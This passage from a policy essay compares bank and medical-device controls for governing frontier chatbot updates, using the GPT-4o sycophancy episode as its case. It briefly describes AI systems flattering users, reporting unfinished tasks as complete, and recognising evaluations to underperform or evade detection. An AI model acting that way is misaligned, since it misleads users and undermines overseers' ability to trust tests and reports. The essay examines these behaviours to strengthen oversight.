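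| Combined changes | Test the final version with all its changes together, including memory and the system prompt. |
| Stopping rule | Keep the current version if the new one fails any limit. Pause training on ratings after two failures in a row. |

With 2,000 pairs, the standard error at the 5 per cent limit is about half a percentage point, so a rise to 8 per cent would be easy to detect. Testing takes little effort compared with collecting 1,000 X-rays that show collapsed lungs.

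It is much harder to know what to put in the table. Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye for no reason, and nobody would have thought to set a limit on goodbyes. A developer can make such surprises less likely by restricting what may change, as the plan does by capping the weight on ratings. A developer that publishes its limits may also train towards them and neglect everything else. It can reduce this problem by keeping the questions secret from its training staff. Some surprises will still get through, so a frontier developer can't rely on a plan as heavily as the X-ray manufacturer can.

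Outsiders can check and dispute a developer's compliance with its framework only if the framework is public. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework and forbids materially misleading statements about its compliance. According to Fortune (2026), a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied.

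A developer can also rewrite its framework. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change with a justification, so it can loosen a limit before telling anyone. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework after a model came close to a critical threshold for cyber risk. The revision may well make the rules stricter. But a limit on flattery would be more credible if the developer had to announce any loosening before it took effect.

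### Review triggered by cumulative change

Small updates are more likely to add up if users keep rewarding the same thing. It is reasonable to assume that chatbot users will, because people's liking for agreement will not reverse within a month, whereas fraudsters often change tactics. At one version every five hours, Cursor could release about 1,750 versions of Composer in a year.

Suppose a chatbot corrected 92 per cent of mistaken users at its last full review, and each update lowers that share by 0.3 percentage points. If a three-point drop triggers a new review, the review would come after the tenth update. That would take two years for a developer that releases five updates a year, and about two days for one that updates every five hours. A developer that updates slowly therefore also needs a time limit, such as the six months in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI can skip the six-monthly update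 to its report if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed since it last updated the report. This comparison is cumulative, but it measures capability and could miss a steady change in the model's manner.

A developer can compare a frontier model with a fixed baseline on a few behaviours for which a change in one direction is a reason to worry, such as correcting fewer mistaken users, encouraging more return visits or reporting more unfinished tasks as complete. Better mathematics would not count towards the limit on change, however large the improvement. A limit on total change would trigger constant reviews of welcome improvements, because users want these models to improve quickly and almost every result will differ from the original after a year.

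A cumulative trigger is useful for Composer but would have added little in the GPT-4o case, where the trouble came from one large update.

### Validators who can block a release

Independent reviewers can notice problems that no test measures, as OpenAI's testers did in April 2025. Giving them the power to block a release makes sense if their concerns are informative and the people who want the release would otherwise ignore them. Both conditions seem to have been true of GPT-4o.

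This power leads to false alarms. Suppose 5 per cent of updates are harmful, and testers feel uneasy about 80 per cent of the harmful ones and 30 per cent of the good ones. Out of 1,000 updates, they would object to 40 harmful ones and 285 good ones, so only about one objection in eight would be right. A developer that cancelled every update they objected to would lose the 285 good ones.

A validator needs only the power to delay an update for a few days, not to cancel it, while someone designs a test for her concern. For example, if a tester says the model feels slightly off, the developer can have readers compare 500 old and new replies without knowing which is which, and ask them what changed. If they find no problem, the developer can release the update with a written explanation. A short delay can be justified even if such objections are rarely correct, when a correct one would spare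 millions of people a bad update.

Frontier developers don't generally have to give anyone this power. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits from SB 53, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leadership can reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision.

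In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The programme, which has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication, should make the reviewers more independent than a bank's own validators. But published criticism forces a change only if the company cares enough about its reputation.

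### Tests that user feedback does not influence

A developer that trains a chatbot on ratings, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, needs to test the chatbot against answers written independently of those ratings. For the question about medicines, pharmacists could write the correct answers without seeing the chatbot's replies or the ratings those replies received.

Testing against a reference standard is harder when people disagree about the correct answer. Pharmacists can agree about most combinations of medicines, but no panel can supply one for whether someone should leave her husband or whether a carbon tax is good policy. If the developer chooses the panel, the test could simply replace users' preferences with the panel's.

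A developer can still test for flattery on disputed questions. It can ask about a carbon tax twice, posing once as a supporter and once as an opponent, and keep everything else the same. The chatbot may reasonably choose different examples for each. If it tells both that the evidence is on their side, at least one answer is wrong, and the tester doesn't need to know which. The paired questions in the draft plan use this method.

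A chatbot that gives everyone the same bad answer will pass this test, so the developer needs reference answers where experts agree and paired questions elsewhere. Someone also has to grade thousands of replies. If the grader is a language model trained on the same ratings, it may share the chatbot's bias toward agreeing with users, so people should check a random sample of its grades.

### A rehearsed rollback

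An instant rollback of GPT-4o would have shortened the five-day episode by only about one day, because most of the time went on recognising the problem and deciding what to do. A useful rehearsal would therefore cover both the engineering and the decision, including who can order a rollback on a Sunday night and what evidence they need.

Similarly, Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC framework explains that for more consequential or autonomous uses, a bank may document and test how it would detect a failure, suspend the system and recover. This control carries over easily to frontier systems because it requires only a safe earlier version and the means to run it, not a single intended use or an agreed correct answer.

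The earlier version might not be safe, though. Suppose version 11 introduced a tendency to flatter and version 12 fixed a flaw that let users extract dangerous instructions. Returning to version 10 would remove the flattery but bring back the flaw. The developer can keep some protections outside the weights, such as a separate filter that checks replies, so that they stay in place when the weights change. The developer can also rehearse the rollback to find out, before an emergency, whether the current filter works with the old model.

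A rollback also cannot undo what people have already done on the chatbot's advice, and changing the model could interrupt agents in the middle of long tasks. These are reasons to prepare the rollback carefully and to limit how many people receive a new version at first, but they do not make it safer to keep a faulty version in service.

### Where the analogy is weakest

A device regulator assesses whether a product is safe and effective for its intended use, but a general-purpose chatbot has thousands of uses, many of which its developer has never considered. SB 53 requires developers to state a model's intended uses, but a developer could answer "general assistance" and give a reviewer very little to test.

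Banks offer a partial way around this, since they rate models by the harm their errors could do. A chatbot developer can look at what people ask, choose the subjects where a bad answer could do serious damage, such as medicines, self-harm and large financial decisions, and set limits for each. This won't rate the model as a whole. Goemans and colleagues suggest governing the companies that provide frontier models and the systems people build on them, as well as the models themselves. Bank supervisors already work this way.

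Both regimes also assume that a model will perform about as well in use as it does in tests. That is reasonable for the X-ray model, which can't tell whether a scan belongs to a test set, but a language model may recognise a test. OpenAI's governance framework describes three levels of risk from loss of control. At the lowest, a model can understand that it is being evaluated if prompted, and may subtly underperform when instructed to. At the next, it can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. Passing a release test therefore becomes weaker evidence of performance in use as models become more capable, a problem with no close equivalent in banking or radiology.

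Developers can respond by monitoring what the model does outside tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes containing models during research, testing their alignment and monitoring them closely during internal use, and adding further safeguards after public release. If a chatbot corrects 95 per cent of mistaken users in tests but only 85 per cent in a sample of real conversations, the developer should find out why before trusting the test again. The reason may simply be that real conversations are harder. This monitoring is expensive. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent in computing costs. Reading people's conversations also intrudes on their privacy, even when it is done for their safety.

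Rare harms matter more when a model has many users. An update that harms one person in 10,000 will harm 50,000 people if it reaches 500 million. A staged release can limit this, for instance by giving the update to only 1 per cent of users for the first week. But users may take months to become dependent on a chatbot, and a one-week trial will not show this. Goemans and colleagues raise a related worry about monoculture, in which a few models dominate and a subtle flaw therefore spreads everywhere. By contrast, a faulty model at even a large bank mainly affects that bank's customers.

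Operators have the opposite problem, because they may know exactly which errors matter but have no access to the weights. A pharmacy chain that builds an assistant on another company's model can't inspect the model's training or reverse an update. The chain would not count as a frontier developer under the RAISE Act, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains, so the law's duties on updates would not apply to it. It can keep a reference set of its own questions and run it on every new version, but this only protects customers if the supplier gives notice of updates and lets the chain stay on the old version until testing is finished. Developers should offer both, with a deadline for switching, because an operator that stays on an old version indefinitely will miss security fixes.

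### The GPT-4o update under both regimes

Neither regime applied to GPT-4o, but suppose OpenAI had treated the April 2025 update the way a careful bank treats a change to a material model.

Reviewers would have had the best chance of stopping the update when they examined its conceptual soundness and asked why a thumbs-up should indicate a good answer. OpenAI had already discussed the risk of sycophancy, so a competent reviewer would have had grounds to demand a test for it before approving a new reward signal based on ratings. But if OpenAI had used only measured results to decide whether a change was material, the update might have gone through without a full review because its scores were favourable.

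The release would probably have passed outcomes analysis. OpenAI had few records of whether the model's answers had helped people, so reviewers would have fallen back on the favourable A/B test. The testers' unease could then have stopped the release, but only if someone with the authority to block the release had shared it. That person would have had to overrule good test results because of a feeling, without knowing that sycophancy was the problem. Ongoing monitoring could have helped only after release, and OpenAI noticed the fault within about three days anyway.

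Under a device-style plan, the result would have depended mostly on how OpenAI described its permitted changes. If the plan had listed each reward signal, adding a separate signal based on ratings would have required a new submission, and the update would have stopped there. If the plan had allowed OpenAI to "improve replies using user feedback", the same signal could have passed as an authorised change. The FDA discourages such vague descriptions for devices, but a developer of a general-purpose chatbot would have strong reasons to ask for one.

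The impact assessment might also have caught the problem, because a manufacturer has to consider its changes together. A reviewer could have asked whether memory and ratings would both encourage agreement, but she would have been working from a plan, without measurements of the two changes combined.

The plan's acceptance tests would then have passed the update, since none measured sycophancy. A thorough reviewer might have prevented this earlier by comparing the tests with OpenAI's published rules for its models, which discouraged sycophancy. This comparison takes little technical skill, and any developer could be required to make it.

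The right question is easier to identify in hindsight. In April 2025 a reviewer might have had twenty plausible concerns and time to test five. A random choice would have had a one in four chance of including sycophancy, although what OpenAI already knew should have improved those odds. The bank-style review seems slightly more likely to have caught the fault, because its reviewers can question anything about the model's design, but the device-style plan would have been harder to override, because releasing a change outside an authorised plan breaks the law.

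### How much delay is worth accepting

Every control that delays harmful updates also delays good ones, including repairs. When OpenAI saw that GPT-4o was misbehaving, it changed the system prompt that night. A rule requiring two weeks of review for any prompt change would have left users with the worse version for longer.

A rough calculation shows how long a review can take before the delay does more harm than the review prevents. Suppose 5 per cent of updates are harmful, a review catches 60 per cent of those, and a harmful update does 20 times as much damage per day as a good update does good. If the developer would otherwise take five days to notice and withdraw a harmful update, the review prevents, on average, harm equal to 0.05 × 0.6 × 20 × 5 = 3 days of a good update's benefit. Each day of review loses 0.95 days of that benefit, because it delays the 95 per cent of updates that are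 good. The review is therefore worthwhile if it takes about three days or less.

| Time before the developer would notice the fault | Longest review worth doing |
|---|---|
| 5 hours | About 3 hours |
| 5 days | About 3 days |
| 90 days | About 57 days |

The inputs are invented, and different ones would give different limits. But the time a developer should spend on review rises in proportion to how long a fault would go unnoticed. Cursor can defend very fast updates for errors that crash a program at once, but that speed is much harder to defend for security flaws that take weeks to appear, or for a chatbot that gradually makes lonely people dependent on it.

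Developers can be allowed to release repairs faster than other updates. Returning to a version that reviewers have already passed should need no new approval, and an urgent fix could go out after a short set of tests, with the full review afterward. US bank supervisors accept a similar exception when a bank urgently needs a model it has not yet validated. The developer should have to publicly disclose each use of the exception and set a date for finishing the review, because a company under pressure from competitors will be tempted to call every update a repair.
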